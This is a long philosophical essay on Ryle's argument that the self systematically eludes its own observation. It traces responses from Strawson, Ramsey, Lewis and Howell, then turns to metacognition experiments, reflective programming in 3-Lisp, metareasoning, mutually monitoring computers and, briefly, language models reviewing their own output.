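In two later papers, Strawson says more about what kind of self-awareness this could be. Strawson (2015), in *Self-intimation*, calls the view "very paradoxical". If being aware of itself is part of what makes awareness what it is, then it seems that awareness must already exist, as its own object, before it can exist. An act that checked itself would face the same problem. Strawson asks whether a thing's existence can depend on a relation it has to itself, and suggests that perhaps the existence of awareness does.

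In *Self-awareness* (2022), Strawson offers a new argument for his first step. Suppose someone has an experience of red. Having that experience is one of her properties, and in having this property, she experiences having it. To experience a thing's having a property is to experience the thing, so she experiences herself. A critic may say that she must then also experience experiencing it, and so on. Strawson replies that no regress begins, because the ever-longer descriptions all apply to the same state.

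Strawson also considers the joke objection that people do not dance dancing when they dance, so there is no reason they should experience experiencing. He answers that experiencing *is* experiencing experiencing, and that this amounts to the tautology "experiencing is experiencing".

That answer protects the claim, but if the claim is a tautology, Ryle could accept it, since he never denied that people in pain feel it. If it is supposed to go further, and to mean that people know something about their experiences just by having them, we can ask what they know. A flustered man may sincerely deny that he is irritated. Strawson allows for such mistakes, and writes that human beings can be astonishingly ignorant of themselves while knowing themselves fully in his sense. But this full knowledge does not help the man to recognise his irritation, and Ryle wanted a theory of self-knowledge to explain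 that recognition.

In the 2022 paper, Strawson also denies that basic self-awareness includes any sense of "me" or "mine". On his view, a newborn baby can have it without any idea of itself. He still thinks the subject is its own object and stands in a real relation to itself, but he is less sure that it represents itself, because the connection may be too close for representation. Other philosophers think it is too close even to be a relation. Strawson writes that he cannot resolve this disagreement, "only report it".

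If Brentano and Strawson are right, every experience is a counterexample to Ryle's premise that no act is its own object, but they have to explain how an experience can depend on being its own object. Zahavi avoids that difficulty by denying that the experience is an object at all, so his view provides no counterexample. He can say instead that Ryle's premise concerns things like commenting and observing, and that feeling a pain is neither.

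On Zahavi's view, a woman with a toothache does not need a second act to be aware of her pain, and Ryle's argument gives her no reason to think that any of the pain is hidden from her. But if she decides that the pain is worse than yesterday's, she has made a judgement about it, and if she then wonders whether she is exaggerating, she has to make another judgement about the first.

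## Whether what escapes is harmless

The woman with the toothache can keep judging her own judgements, but she will never have judged the latest one. Ryle accepted this and thought it harmless, because she can always judge that one next. He concluded that the unjudged judgement is no reason to believe in a hidden self.

Ryle was resisting the mistake of inferring "there is something that always escapes" from "something always escapes". Somebody in the world is always sneezing, but it does not follow that one person never stops. Ryle's argument therefore removes one reason for believing in a hidden self. It does not prove that there is no such thing, and someone who believes in a soul on other grounds could accept every step. Ryle had to rely on the rest of his book to deny the soul outright.

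### Timing, logic and consequence

People may find Ryle's conclusion reassuring for different reasons. They may think that an act of self-observation escapes only temporarily, since the person can observe it later. They may think that it escapes as a matter of logic, so that missing it is no more a defect in her than failing to be taller than herself. Or they may think that missing it makes no practical difference. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs separate support.

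Ryle made the claim about logic when he called self-commentary "logically condemned", and the claim about timing when he described the singing-master as "always a day late for the fair". Calling the escape "merely temporal" misrepresents Ryle if "merely" implies that a quick enough person would leave nothing out. Removing the delay would not help, because if an editor published a whole series of reviews on the same day, the last one would still be unreviewed.

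The phrase is fairer if it means only that each individual omission can be corrected later. Even then, Ryle wrote only that an omitted act "may" be the target of the next comment. Most acts never receive a comment, and a person never comments on her own last comment.

For acts that check other acts, timing and logic are not rival explanations, because logic is what makes the check come later.

None of this settles whether the escape matters. Even if a later act can observe each act of self-observation, it may come too late to be useful. A smoke alarm that went off an hour after every fire would detect them all and still be nearly useless. The escape could also be harmful even if it is logically necessary. It is logically necessary that a sleeping watchman is not awake, but his being asleep still makes burglary easier.

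Some of Ryle's critics think that later comments never catch what really escapes. Others accept that later comments can catch it, but raise objections about what is lost through the delay.

### Ramsey on what "I" means

Ian Ramsey, who compared the self to an endless series, was an Oxford philosopher of religion and later Bishop of Durham. He took the title of his 1955 paper, "The Systematic Elusiveness of 'I'", from Ryle's section heading. Tilley (2007), in *The Systematic Elusiveness of God*, notes that Ramsey challenged only Ryle's argument about identity.

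Ramsey held that "I" eludes all language that reports observations and has a logical status of its own, as Pye (1979) explains in *A study of the doctrines of freedom and immortality*. He thought that even a complete list of the observable facts about a woman and her past thoughts and feelings would leave out part of what she means by "I". Ramsey agreed that Hume had noticed a feeling of his own identity when he looked back over his perceptions, but thought Hume was wrong to assume that this feeling could rest only on those past perceptions. In Ramsey's view, Hume should also have considered the awareness a person has while looking back.

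If Ramsey is right, waiting does not help. Tomorrow's list can include today's comment, but it will still be a list.

He also applied the idea to free decisions. He said that a wink on the promenade at New Brighton differs significantly from a blink that cleans the eye, although the eyelid falls in both. If someone keeps asking a man why he freely did something, the man will eventually run out of causes. He can then answer only that he chose to do it and, in the end, "Because I'm I".

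Ryle had a good reply to the example of the wink, which was that a list of movements can be incomplete even when nothing is hidden. He pointed out that "the bird is migrating" conveys more than "the bird is flying south", since it helps to explain the flight and lets us predict what the bird will do next. Yet only one thing need be going on, the bird's flight south. Similarly, someone who reports only that an eyelid fell has left out that the man winked, but not a second event behind the eyelid.

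Ryle could reply to the more general claim with his account of index words. A woman with amnesia could read a complete biography of herself without realising that it is about her. When she exclaims "That's me!", she has learned something important, but her biographer had not left out any part of her. In the same way, a man in a windowless room could have a complete timetable of the day's events and not know which was happening now. We do not conclude that a hidden Present is missing from the timetable. Ramsey was right that no list of facts can replace "I", but the same is true of "now".

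Tilley reports that a year after the paper, Ramsey conceded that this claim about "I" might not trouble Ryle. Ramsey and Ryle also had similar views on how people become aware of themselves. As Ogden notes in *Some Reflections on Our Knowledge of Other Selves*, Ramsey thought that people become aware of themselves as they become aware of others, and that anyone who uses the word "I" is committed to there being several persons. Ryle's child, who learns to tease himself by teasing other people, would fit this view well.

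Ryle and Ramsey differed over how much to conclude from what a list leaves out. Ramsey wanted to show that talk about God can be meaningful even though observation cannot confirm it, and he argued that the same is true of talk about oneself. He thought that in both cases people have what he called a disclosure. In Dolley's account, *'God,' 'I' and Ian Ramsey*, this resembles seeing the point of a joke, because the person notices a deeper significance in what was already in view, not an additional object. But Dolley warns that a disclosure may be like a mirage, since people sometimes realise that they had not seen the point after all. Ryle could accept that people have such experiences but deny that they reveal anything about a person that nobody could find out another way.

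### Lewis on knowing oneself without looking

In *The Elusive Self*, the philosopher H. D. Lewis defended the kind of dualism that Ryle attacked. He held that each person is a subject who has experiences but is not one of them, nor any pattern in them. He agreed with Hume that nobody finds this subject by looking inward, and he thought looking back would not find it either, because both reveal only thoughts, moods and sensations. Yet he thought everyone knows it perfectly well simply by having experiences, and wrote, "I am aware of myself in being myself."

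Lewis imagines that a house has collapsed and someone inside is screaming. People outside may wonder which occupant is in pain. In the dark, one of the victims may be unsure whether the blood he feels comes from his own leg or his neighbour's. But if he is in pain, he cannot wonder whose pain it is. Lewis adds that nobody can conceive of a "floating" pain that belongs to no one, and concludes that wherever there is sensation, even in a worm, there is a subject that has it.

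On this view, the subject never escaped awareness, so there was no need to observe it with a further act. The singing-master may always have one more sound to parody, but he knows all along that he is the one singing.

Ryle's best reply, in the chapter of *The Concept of Mind* after the one on self-knowledge, is that having a sensation is not observing it. A cobbler cannot feel the wearer's shoe pinch, and philosophers tend to infer that the wearer is witnessing something private. Ryle denied that the wearer witnesses the pinch at all, because observing is an attempt to find something out. People can observe carefully or carelessly, but nobody has a tingle carelessly. So Ryle and Lewis agreed that having a pain is not a way of inspecting it.

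Ryle also compared pains to catches in a ball game to explain why one person cannot have another's pain. Nobody else can make my catches or frown my frowns, because a catch or a frown belongs to whoever makes it. By the same reasoning, a catch that nobody makes is as inconceivable as a pain that nobody feels, but this gives us no reason to believe in a catcher distinct from the player on the field.

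The comparison explains the victim's certainty less well. Two fielders who collide under a high ball might briefly wonder which of them caught it, but the victim cannot wonder whose pain he feels. Ryle could answer that the victim did not have to identify the pain's owner at all, so his certainty does not show unusual accuracy in identifying him. That is plausible, but Lewis could still point to a real difference between pains and catches.

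But Lewis needed more than this certainty. He believed that the same subject lasts through a person's whole life, and that it would have been the same even if all of that person's experiences had been different. The victim cannot learn either from his pain. He has to rely on memory to know that he was also the person who ate breakfast that morning, and he cannot learn from anything he feels whether he would have been the same subject if his life had been different.

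Lewis admitted that if someone asked him what the subject was, apart from its thoughts and pains, he would be "wholly nonplussed". Metzler, one of his graduate students, objected that on this theory the difference between one self and another is "unintelligible but recognisable". Lewis accepted that he could say no more, but he did not think this was a fault, because every explanation has to stop somewhere. His own stops too early, because he has not yet given a reason to think that the subject he knows is anything other than the person with the pain. Ryle never doubted that people have pains.

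### The observer who is never observed

Someone might grant that every act of observing can itself be observed and still say that Ryle has missed the point. Whenever a woman observes one of her own acts of observing, she is the observer again, and she never seems to observe the observer.

Ryle could compare this to a queue. As long as people keep joining, somebody is always last, but nobody stays last for long. Last place is a position we can define exactly, as having nobody behind you, and not an extra person whom everyone has failed to notice. Similarly, the observer's role belongs to whichever act is now commenting on another. Anyone can describe that role, as Ryle did, even though no act has yet commented on the one that currently fills it.

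In *Subjectivity and the Elusiveness of the Self*, Howell (2010) gives a different explanation of why the observer seems to be missing, and the queue is no reply to it. He argues that a person's self is elusive to her in a way that her own mental states and ordinary objects are not. To show this, he first has to escape a dilemma he adapts from the philosopher Sydney Shoemaker.

Suppose that to perceive something a person must have a sense impression of it, which might mislead her. Then she does not perceive herself, but she does not perceive her pains either, because she has no impression of a pain in addition to the pain itself. Suppose instead that perceiving a thing's properties is enough to perceive the thing, as we perceive a table by seeing its colour and shape. If pains and thoughts are properties of the person who has them, she perceives herself whenever she notices one. So it seems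 that the self is either no more elusive than a pain or not elusive at all.

Howell replies that perceiving a property does not always make us aware of the thing that has it, since a person can hear a cat's miaow without finding the cat. He holds that it does so only when we perceive the property as part of the thing. For example, nobody can see the roundness of a gramophone record without seeing the record. But a record may also have the property of being a recording of a Brahms concerto, and someone listening to the concerto can forget the record.

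Mental states are like the concerto in this respect, according to Howell. A man who is asked whether he believes it is raining looks out of the window, not into his mind. The belief is his, but having it makes him aware of the weather, not of himself. He can also step back and examine the belief or a sensation, but then he is treating it as an object in front of him, and it no longer seems to be part of whoever is examining it. Howell imagines Hume finding a low hum that was present whenever he was thinking. Hume would have had no reason to suppose the hum was himself.

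If Howell is right, waiting does not remove this kind of elusiveness. When a woman remembers the sea she looked at yesterday, she is aware of the sea again but no closer to perceiving the one who saw it. Ryle's explanation that each comment leaves out only itself would then be incomplete, because it would not explain why she still cannot perceive the self when she looks back.

But Howell thinks that selves exist and that the best candidates for them are brains, which other people can examine, so he does not conclude that the self is hidden. A woman knows that her pain is hers, but he distinguishes this from perceiving the self that has the pain. He disagrees with Ryle's explanation of the self's elusiveness but agrees that the elusiveness gives no reason to believe in anything beyond the reach of inquiry.

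Ryle would have objected to looking for the self among sensations. He compared asking how we observe a sensation to asking how we spell a letter of the alphabet. Letters are neither easy nor hard to spell, because they have no spelling. Similarly, if sensations cannot be observed, it is misleading to say that the self is harder to observe than they are. But Ryle did allow that people *notice* their sensations, so Howell can restate his contrast in terms of noticing. A woman can notice a tickle, but from the inside she does not notice something else that has the tickle.

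### What a later comment can put right

Ryle's argument rules out one kind of harm. If an act of judgement or control governed everything else a person did and nobody could ever examine it, she could not correct its mistakes. On Ryle's account, however, every higher-order act is open to criticism. The argument also weakens the excuse that a man's cruelty did not come from his real self, since he cannot support it by pointing out that his real self always eludes him.

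Even when someone could comment on an act, they might never do so, or their comment might be mistaken or come too late. People can also run out of useful things to say about their own judgements long before they stop making them.

### How many times people can judge their own judgements

Ryle set no limit on how many levels of comment a person can add, each about the one before. Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition*, tested how many levels people can reach before their judgements are no better than chance. They recruited twelve experienced observers, including three of themselves. On each trial two striped patches appeared for half a second, and the participant chose the one with the wider stripes. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that each participant would be right about three times in four.

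They counted this choice as the first-order decision, so the participant's first comment on it was a second-order judgement.

| Order | What the participant judged | How often |
|---|---|---|
| First | Which patch has the wider stripes? | Every trial |
| Second | Is my confidence in that choice high or low? | Every trial |
| Third | Which of my last two confidence ratings was the better guide to whether I was right? | Every two trials |
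| Fourth | Is my confidence in that comparison high or low? | Every two trials |

The third-order judgement is harder to grasp than the others. Suppose a participant knows she is only guessing on one trial and reports low confidence. On the next, she feels slightly surer than usual and reports high confidence, but is not certain the rating is justified. The low rating is probably the better one, since she was surer that she was guessing than that she was right. On average, participants preferred a low rating to a high one on 34 per cent of trials, so they were not simply picking the choice they felt more confident about.

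Each participant completed 800 trials in about an hour. Their judgements were better than chance at every order. They were right more often when they reported high confidence than low confidence, and this difference was greater for the ratings they had picked as better guides. The contrast between the ratings they picked and those they rejected was greater when they were confident in the comparison.

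These judgements became less useful at higher orders. Recht and colleagues compared the participants with an ideal observer, a mathematical model that makes the best possible use of the same visual evidence. The participants tended to fall further below this ideal as the order rose, though a few did better at a higher order than at a lower one. Even the ideal observer gains less from each further judgement. The researchers calculated that telling an ideal observer from someone answering at random might take up to 8,000 trials at the fifth order, for about the same precision as at the third. That would be roughly ten hours at the pace of the experiment. They concluded that judgements beyond the fourth order are unlikely to be usable in real life.

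This supports Ryle in one way, since the participants could judge their judgements of their judgements, and nothing suggests that a special faculty took over at some level. The results also suggest that leaving the last judgement unchecked may do little harm, at least in a task like this one, because another check would add so little. But we can't infer from twelve experienced observers looking at stripes how well people judge their own motives or their treatment of their friends.

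The experiment also suggests why a person cannot correct every mistake by reviewing it again. The researchers' preferred model includes two kinds of random error. One affects only the answer a participant gives at the time, so her next judgement can escape it. The other damages the evidence itself, so it affects every later judgement. The statistical case for this model over a simpler one was modest, but the distinction also applies outside the laboratory. A witness can correct a slip of the tongue by consulting her memory, but if the memory is wrong, she may confirm her mistake each time she consults it.

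### When memory has changed

Dennett gives an extreme version of this problem in *Consciousness Explained* (1991). Suppose a woman without glasses runs past you. A moment later, an older memory of a woman with glasses interferes, and you sincerely report that the runner wore glasses. On what Dennett calls the Orwellian account, after the falsified archives in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, you saw the runner correctly and your brain then replaced the memory. On the Stalinesque account, named after Stalin's show trials, your brain added the glasses before you were conscious of her, so you had a false experience and remembered it accurately.

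If the Orwellian account is true, later review cannot recover the experience as it was. However often you comment on what you saw, you will be describing a memory that has been revised to include glasses. You will also have no reason to suspect a mistake, because the revision left no trace in your memory. Ryle's claim that any act can be the target of the next comment would still be true, but it would not ensure that the comment is accurate.

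Ryle's best reply is that he never claimed our comments on ourselves are accurate. He compared dealing with oneself to handling "a less or more honest and intelligent witness". When witnesses misremember other people, we do not conclude that those people have hidden selves. Often there is also evidence outside the person's memory. A photograph would show that the runner had no glasses, and a letter shows what its writer said about her brother, whatever she later remembers.

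This reply works better for letters than for passing thoughts, which usually leave no record that others can consult. Dennett's own conclusion would help Ryle here. He argued that when the delay is very short, no evidence from the inside or the outside could distinguish the Orwellian account from the Stalinesque one, and that there is then no fact about which is true. If so, there was no original experience, fixed in every detail, for the revision to destroy. But this applies only to very short intervals. If a man spends several years revising his memory of a quarrel, there was certainly a fact about what he thought at the time. That fact may be lost for good, even though nothing in the logic of self-commentary put it out of reach.

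### Acts that cannot be undone

Even an accurate review may come too late to prevent harm. A surgeon who realises she has cut the wrong artery has caught her mistake one act later, as Ryle said she could, but her patient may already be dying. If review were people's only protection against their own mistakes, the act they had not yet reviewed would always be a danger.

Ryle denied that self-observation is the only protection. He argued that acting carefully is doing one thing in a particular way, not doing it and also watching oneself do it. Driving carefully, for example, includes being ready for a child to run into the road. A man who hums while he walks is doing two things, and he can stop either and continue the other, but a driver cannot hand over the controls of his car and go on exercising the care with which he was driving. If care required a separate act of inspection, that act would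 also have to be careful, so it would need its own inspection, and so on without end.

Commenting on an act while performing it can even interfere with it. Ryle mentions a person who is supposed to be conversing in French but distracts himself by telling himself in English how the conversation is going. Likewise, the surgeon operates more safely if she focuses on the artery than if she focuses on her own attention. So an act she has not yet reviewed need not be careless.

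That answers the suggestion that people act blindly until they review what they have done. It does not guarantee that they act carefully enough, and Ryle admitted that people cannot always tell whether they do. He describes a child who stares hard at a poem, covers his ears and believes he is concentrating, but then cannot recite it. The child can go back to the book, but a surgeon who discovers from the result that her attention had slipped cannot always try again.

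People can reduce this risk by checking an act before the part they cannot take back. A woman who has written an angry letter to her brother can leave it overnight and reread it before deciding whether to post it. In the morning she may catch a cruel sentence she missed the night before. But she will act on her decision to post it before she has seen how well she judged the letter, and if she judged badly, she may not find out until he replies.

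## Programs built in layers that inspect the layers below

Programmers can stop a computer program halfway, inspect its state and then let it continue, because that state is a definite set of values that another program can read. The woman with the letter cannot pause a judgement in this way to look over everything that went into it. Machines therefore make a cleaner test of Ryle's argument than people do. Their records need not fade, and an engineer can find out exactly which step examines which.

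Philosophers first used machines for a more modest purpose, to show that a puzzling feature of minds would also appear in a device that nobody finds puzzling.

### Reporting a state without inspecting it

In "Minds and Machines" (1960), the American philosopher Hilary Putnam compared mental states with the states of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. A table lists, for each state, which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Richard Rorty explains in *Functionalism, machines, and incorrigibility* that Putnam used the comparison to show how a machine could match the "privacy" of the mental.

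Suppose the table makes the machine print "I am in state A" whenever it is in state A. Putnam argued that the machine does not have to find out which state it is in, because being in state A is enough to make it print the words. If it had to compute that it was in state A before acting accordingly, it would need other states to do the computing, and it would then have to compute that it was in those. By contrast, the machine needs a test to report that one of its vacuum tubes has failed, and the test may go wrong.

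Ryle had said that a person can be ready to say what she is doing without having watched herself do it, and Putnam's machine shows one way this could happen. Such reports can still be wrong, since a careless programmer could put the same words under state B, and the machine would print them there too. The report is also not quite simultaneous with the state. A Turing machine prints one symbol at each step, so if it spelled out the sentence, it would be in state A for the first letter and in other states for the rest. James had made a similar point about the man who says "I feel tired".

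Rorty argued that the notion of a functional state, meaning a state defined by what it does in a system, cannot by itself clarify what a mental state is. He may be right, but Putnam's example does not depend on this. It shows only that a system can report a state without first inspecting it.

### The part that a brain cannot examine in itself

In "Asymmetries and Mind-Body Perplexities" (1970), the philosopher Keith Gunderson tried to explain why people find it so hard to believe that they are wholly physical. Carpenter (2018) discusses his explanation in *Neutral Monism Against the Qualiophiles*. A physical account of the mind seemed quite convincing to Gunderson when he applied it to anyone but himself. He could accept it for any one aspect of himself, but he boggled at "every aspect being simultaneously so describable".

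Gunderson supposed that some processing centre in the brain cannot process information about its own processing. A woman with such a brain can investigate herself only up to a certain point, which he called P. She can investigate other people beyond P, and she finds the same kind of thing there as she found before it. She has therefore learned indirectly what lies beyond P in herself. But nothing she learns about a stranger's cortex will seem to explain the part of herself that she cannot reach, and she will be tempted to assign her thoughts and feelings to that part.

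If a warehouse has two identical scanners, and each lists every object in the building except itself, each scanner will appear on the other's list. An engineer who compares the lists has no reason to think that the object missing from either is unusual. Gunderson made the same point about eyes. Nobody supposes that her own eyes have a special property that makes them invisible to her, since everyone else can see them and she can see theirs.

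Gunderson knew Ryle's work and contributed an essay, *Philosophy and computer simulation* (1970), to a collection about him. But Gunderson's explanation, as Carpenter describes it, starts from a supposed limit of the brain, whereas Ryle's starts from the logic of higher-order acts. If surgeons could give the woman a second processing centre to examine the first, she might get beyond P, but by Ryle's argument she would still leave out the new centre's latest act. An advantage of Gunderson's explanation is that, unlike Ryle's, it covers parts of her that she could never examine, however long she waited.

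Gunderson also argued from logic that, to represent all of her own representing, the woman would need something like a sentence that contains itself, and "no whole sentence can be one of its own constituents". That is true of sentences, but it proves less than it seems to, because some programs contain enough to print their own text without containing a complete copy of it.

From this Gunderson concluded that he was the same kind of thing he found other people to be, and he presented the conclusion as neutral about what minds ultimately are. Carpenter fairly objects that it is not neutral, because it treats outside descriptions as closer to the truth than what a person finds in her own case. Gunderson's explanation is still useful without the conclusion, because if a purely physical brain would have a blind spot, then having one is no evidence of being more than a physical brain.

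### How a program can examine its own running

Gunderson had to suppose that part of the brain cannot process its own processing. Brian Cantwell Smith designed a programming language, 3-Lisp, in which one can say exactly what a program can and cannot examine in itself. He described it in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Procedural Reflection in Programming Languages* (1982).

3-Lisp depends on interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Given the text `(+ 2 2)`, an interpreter looks up what `+` stands for, adds the two numbers and returns 4. While doing this, it must keep records of the expression it is working on, what each name currently stands for (the environment) and what remains to be done with the result (the continuation). In most languages the running program cannot access these records, although everything it does depends on them.

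In 3-Lisp, a programmer can write a special kind of procedure that runs inside the interpreter. When a program calls one, the interpreter hands its own three records to the procedure instead of working out the call in the ordinary way (Jim des Rivières, *The Implementation of Procedurally Reflective Languages*, 1983). Suppose `x` is 5 and `y` is 7, and the program is working out `(+ x (peek y))`, where `peek` is such a procedure. The interpreter has already found that `x` is 5 when it reaches `peek`.

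| Record | What `peek` receives |
|---|---|
| Expression | `y`, as the programmer wrote it, and not 7 |
| Environment | `x` stands for 5, `y` stands for 7, `+` stands for addition |
| Continuation | Add the result to 5 and finish |

The program has now moved up a level, because some of its own code is examining the computation it was part of. `peek` can look up `y` and pass 7 to the continuation, which gives the usual sum of 12. It can also pass 100, which makes the sum 105, or discard the continuation so that the addition never happens. Des Rivières uses such a procedure to define a command called CATCH, which lets a program jump out of a complicated calculation before it finishes.

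Unlike Ryle's reviewers and singing-masters, who deal with finished performances, `peek` deals with one that is still unfinished. The continuation also contains what was going to happen next. This requires no division of attention, because the addition is paused until `peek` resumes it.

A program that examines itself must distinguish its own symbols from the things they stand for. Smith explains in *Computational Reflections*, a later book about the ideas behind 3-Lisp, that earlier versions of Lisp encouraged confusion between the two. They gave the symbol `3` as the value of both `3` and an expression that names the symbol `3`. This rarely caused programmers trouble, because they knew whether they meant the number or the symbol. A program that reasons about its own text cannot rely on anyone to make that distinction, so 3-Lisp makes it explicit. An expression with a quotation mark before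 it stands for the expression itself, just as a reviewer uses quotation marks to discuss an author's sentence without asserting it.

### Why the design has infinitely many levels

The 3-Lisp interpreter is itself written in 3-Lisp because Smith wanted programs to be able to examine the running of `peek` as well as their own running. If the interpreter were written in another language, they could examine only their own. Because the interpreter is a 3-Lisp program, it needs an interpreter too, which is another copy of the same program, and that copy needs one as well. Programmers call the result a reflective tower. The user's program is at level 0, its interpreter is at level 1, that interpreter's interpreter is at level 2, and the levels continue without end.

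Ordinary computers also have short towers of interpreters. Des Rivières gives the example of a BASIC program. A BASIC interpreter runs the program, and that interpreter is a machine-language program, which a layer of built-in instructions called microcode runs. In a note, he asks whether we can describe what runs the microcode in the same terms, or whether the next level is different in nature. It seems to be different, because the computer's circuits don't need a further program to run them, so the regress stops there.

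The extra levels in 3-Lisp look like a mechanical version of the onion-skins that Ryle thought absurd, but they do little harm. Nearly all of them just run the interpreter on its own text. Des Rivières calls these levels "boring". Anyone who knows the interpreter's text knows what they are doing, so a finite description covers all of them.

A machine can therefore leave them out. Its built-in interpreter, written in a more ordinary way, runs simple programs directly and does exactly what the tower would have done. The machine needs to create a real copy of the 3-Lisp interpreter only when a program puts its own code at a higher level.

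| What the program does | Highest level with the programmer's own code | Copies of the interpreter needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adds two numbers | 0 | 0 |
| Calls `peek` | 1 | 1 |
| Calls a procedure that examines `peek` | 2 | 2 |
| Climbs to level *k* | *k* | *k* |

It may be unclear in advance how high a program will climb. In des Rivières's simple solution, the machine first runs the program as if it will not climb at all. If the program does climb, the machine restarts the whole computation with one more copy of the interpreter in between, and repeats this as often as necessary. It must record anything the user typed, so that it does not ask the same questions twice. Any program that climbs only finitely many levels will eventually run. A program that climbs without end will never finish, but des Rivières thinks this is no worse than what happens in any language when a procedure calls itself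 forever.

This method is slow. If each extra copy made the program ten times slower, three copies would make it a thousand times slower. Des Rivières saw that the machine might not have to start again. The states of neighbouring levels are so closely related that the machine can compute what the interpreter's records would have been if a real copy had been running from the start. It can then create the copy with those records and continue from the same point.

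Coming back down is harder because a programmer who has had control of a higher level may have left something there that will take effect much later, which des Rivières compares to a time bomb. The machine must not discard a level that looks boring if something in it has yet to take effect. He and Smith published a paper on the problem in 1984, and Smith reports that a version of 3-Lisp written by a colleague, Jun Luo, still runs.

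Creating levels on demand resembles Ryle's log, which people consult only when they have a reason to. A believer in onion-skins might borrow this idea and say that the further skins exist only in the sense that people could produce them. That would avoid an infinity of skins, but it would also give up the claim that people are actually conscious of all their mental states. The comparison with Ryle's log is limited, because the machine keeps everything it needs to reconstruct the missing records exactly, and Ryle never claimed that memory does.

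### The level that is running

While `peek` examines the addition, it is itself a running program with its own expression, environment and continuation. These belong to level 2 and are not among the records it has received. `peek` can call another procedure, `inspect`, which runs at level 2 and receives the records of `peek`, but not its own records, which are at level 3. However many levels the program climbs, the code doing the examining does not receive a record of its own current state.

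This is the closest thing in computing to Ryle's last comment. `inspect` could even send a copy of the records down to `peek`, which would then be reading about itself. But the records would describe the state `peek` was in when it called `inspect`, and `peek` has to leave that state before it can read anything.

The interpreter that runs `peek` is an ordinary 3-Lisp program, and `peek` can read every line of it. `peek` can therefore contain a complete account of how programs like itself run, but it lacks the particular values that are changing as it runs. This gap is narrower than the one people imagine when they feel that the self is hidden. A physiologist is in a similar position if she knows in general how a brain reads a page but not what her own neurons are doing as she reads.

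3-Lisp's records also omit some of its workings for reasons unrelated to Ryle's argument. Des Rivières lists error handling, input and output, and the recycling of memory among the omissions, but the designers could have included any of these. A programmer who finds something missing from the records should therefore check whether the designers chose to omit it before attributing its absence to the logic of self-reference.

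In the infinite tower the design describes, each level's state is recorded at the level above, and no level goes unrecorded because there is no highest one. This is the endless series again, in which each act gets a comment from the next. But an interpreter that keeps records in order to run a program is not reviewing the program, any more than a printer reviews the books he prints. And no real machine has an infinite tower. Its built-in interpreter always runs the highest copy, and no level of 3-Lisp records what the built-in interpreter is doing. When the machine creates another copy, this gap in the record moves up one level.

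People outside the tower do not have this problem. In *The Mystery of the Tower Revealed*, Wand and Friedman described the whole tower without using reflection, as one might describe any other program. Smith acknowledges that des Rivières, also working from outside the tower, found and repaired a bug in the code published with the thesis. Adding levels would not correct a mistake in the interpreter's text, because every level runs a copy of it.

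### Deciding where to stop

Designers who want a system to monitor itself seldom want it to keep adding levels that monitor the ones below. In 1990, the psychologists Thomas Nelson and Louis Narens proposed a model of human memory with just two levels. The object level does the learning and remembering. The meta-level receives information about how that is going (monitoring) and changes what the object level does (control). For example, a student learning French judges that she knows the word for "dog" but not the word for "squirrel", so she spends longer studying the second word.

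Nelson and Narens offered their two-level model partly as an answer to Comte, who had objected that an organ cannot observe itself. In their model it does not have to, because one process observes another in the same person. This is a good answer to Comte, but it does not answer Ryle, because nothing in the model monitors the observing process. For example, nothing monitors a student's judgement that she knows the foreign word for "dog". If she made that judgement with the translation in front of her, she may well be wrong and stop studying too soon. Nelson and Narens allowed that a system could have more than two levels, but nothing would monitor the highest one.

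Thinking also takes time, which is a practical reason to stop. In "Principles of Metareasoning" (1991), the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated each computation as an action that is useful only if it might improve what the system does. The system should therefore keep computing only while the expected improvement outweighs the harm from the delay.

Suppose a navigation program has found a route that takes 50 minutes, and another route is equally likely to take 40 minutes or 70. The second route averages 55 minutes, so without more information the program should choose the first. If it checks the traffic, it has an even chance of finding that the second route saves 10 minutes. Otherwise it will keep to the first and lose only the time spent checking. The expected saving is 5 minutes, so the check is worth making only if it takes less time than that.

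But the program also has to work out whether to check. If that takes 4 minutes, it uses up the entire gain from a 1-minute check. The program could first decide whether working this out is worthwhile, but that would take time too. Russell and Wefald used simplifying assumptions to make the estimate quick, such as judging each step of computing as though the system would act immediately after it. They did not look for a system that deliberates perfectly at every level.

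The estimate then goes unexamined while the program is using it. This need not be reckless, because the programmer can test the rule beforehand on thousands of old journeys. She cannot test whether it gives the right answer for today's traffic, but she can find out how often it goes wrong and by how much. Something still goes unexamined, as in Ryle's argument, but the programmer has chosen what it is. A simple rule with a known record is better to leave unchecked than elaborate reasoning that nobody has seen before.

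### Two monitors that watch each other

A designer can have two monitors watch each other instead of adding another monitor above the last one. For example, two computers can send each other a signal every second, and each can raise an alarm if the other's signals stop. Both computers are then watched, though neither is above the other.

Watching for a signal is easy, though, because a computer can send one without waiting for anything. If the monitors review each other's judgements, the latest judgements always remain unreviewed. Suppose that A and B each check the other's work in the first round and give a verdict, and that in every later round each checks the verdict the other gave in the round before. After a hundred rounds, every verdict from the first ninety-nine has been reviewed, but the two latest have not. The arrangement covers both machines, but it leaves two verdicts unreviewed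 where a single chain of reviews would leave one.

The designer cannot remove the remainder by requiring each monitor's verdict to take account of the one the other is forming. If each monitor must read the other's finished verdict before finishing its own, both will wait forever, which programmers call a deadlock. Faster machines do not prevent this. If A may finish without waiting, B can take account of A's verdict, but A will not have taken account of B's.

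A could predict B's verdict instead of waiting for it, much as the pollster allows for the effect of his own forecast. Whether this works depends on the rules the monitors follow. Suppose A approves exactly when it predicts that B will approve, and B follows the same rule about A. Their predictions will both be correct if both approve or both reject. But if A approves exactly when B is going to approve, and B approves exactly when A is going to reject, no pair of verdicts satisfies both rules. Theaetetus's two assertions in Popper's dialogue have the same structure.

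Even correct predictions do not let either monitor check the other. If two accountants each sign the other's books because they expect the other to sign, both predictions come true whatever the books contain. To find a mistake in B's verdict, A needs evidence about how B reached it, and some of that evidence does not exist until B has finished. Even waiting may not help much if A and B are copies of the same program, because a fault that led B to make the mistake may also lead A to miss it.

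## Language models that comment on their own output

Many developers now have a language model, a program that continues a text, review its own work. A developer can ask it a question, send the answer back to the same model with an instruction to look for mistakes, and then ask for a criticism of the criticism. Ryle's argument is relevant to the texts the model produces this way and to the much smaller steps that produce each word.

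### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a language model's layers, and it adds one token, meaning a word or part of a word, to the text. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, it goes like this:

1. The model turns the newest token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers.
2. The vector passes through a stack of layers. Each layer collects information from the vectors of earlier tokens, an operation called attention, then does some further calculation and hands an updated vector to the layer above.
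3. The model converts the top layer's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.
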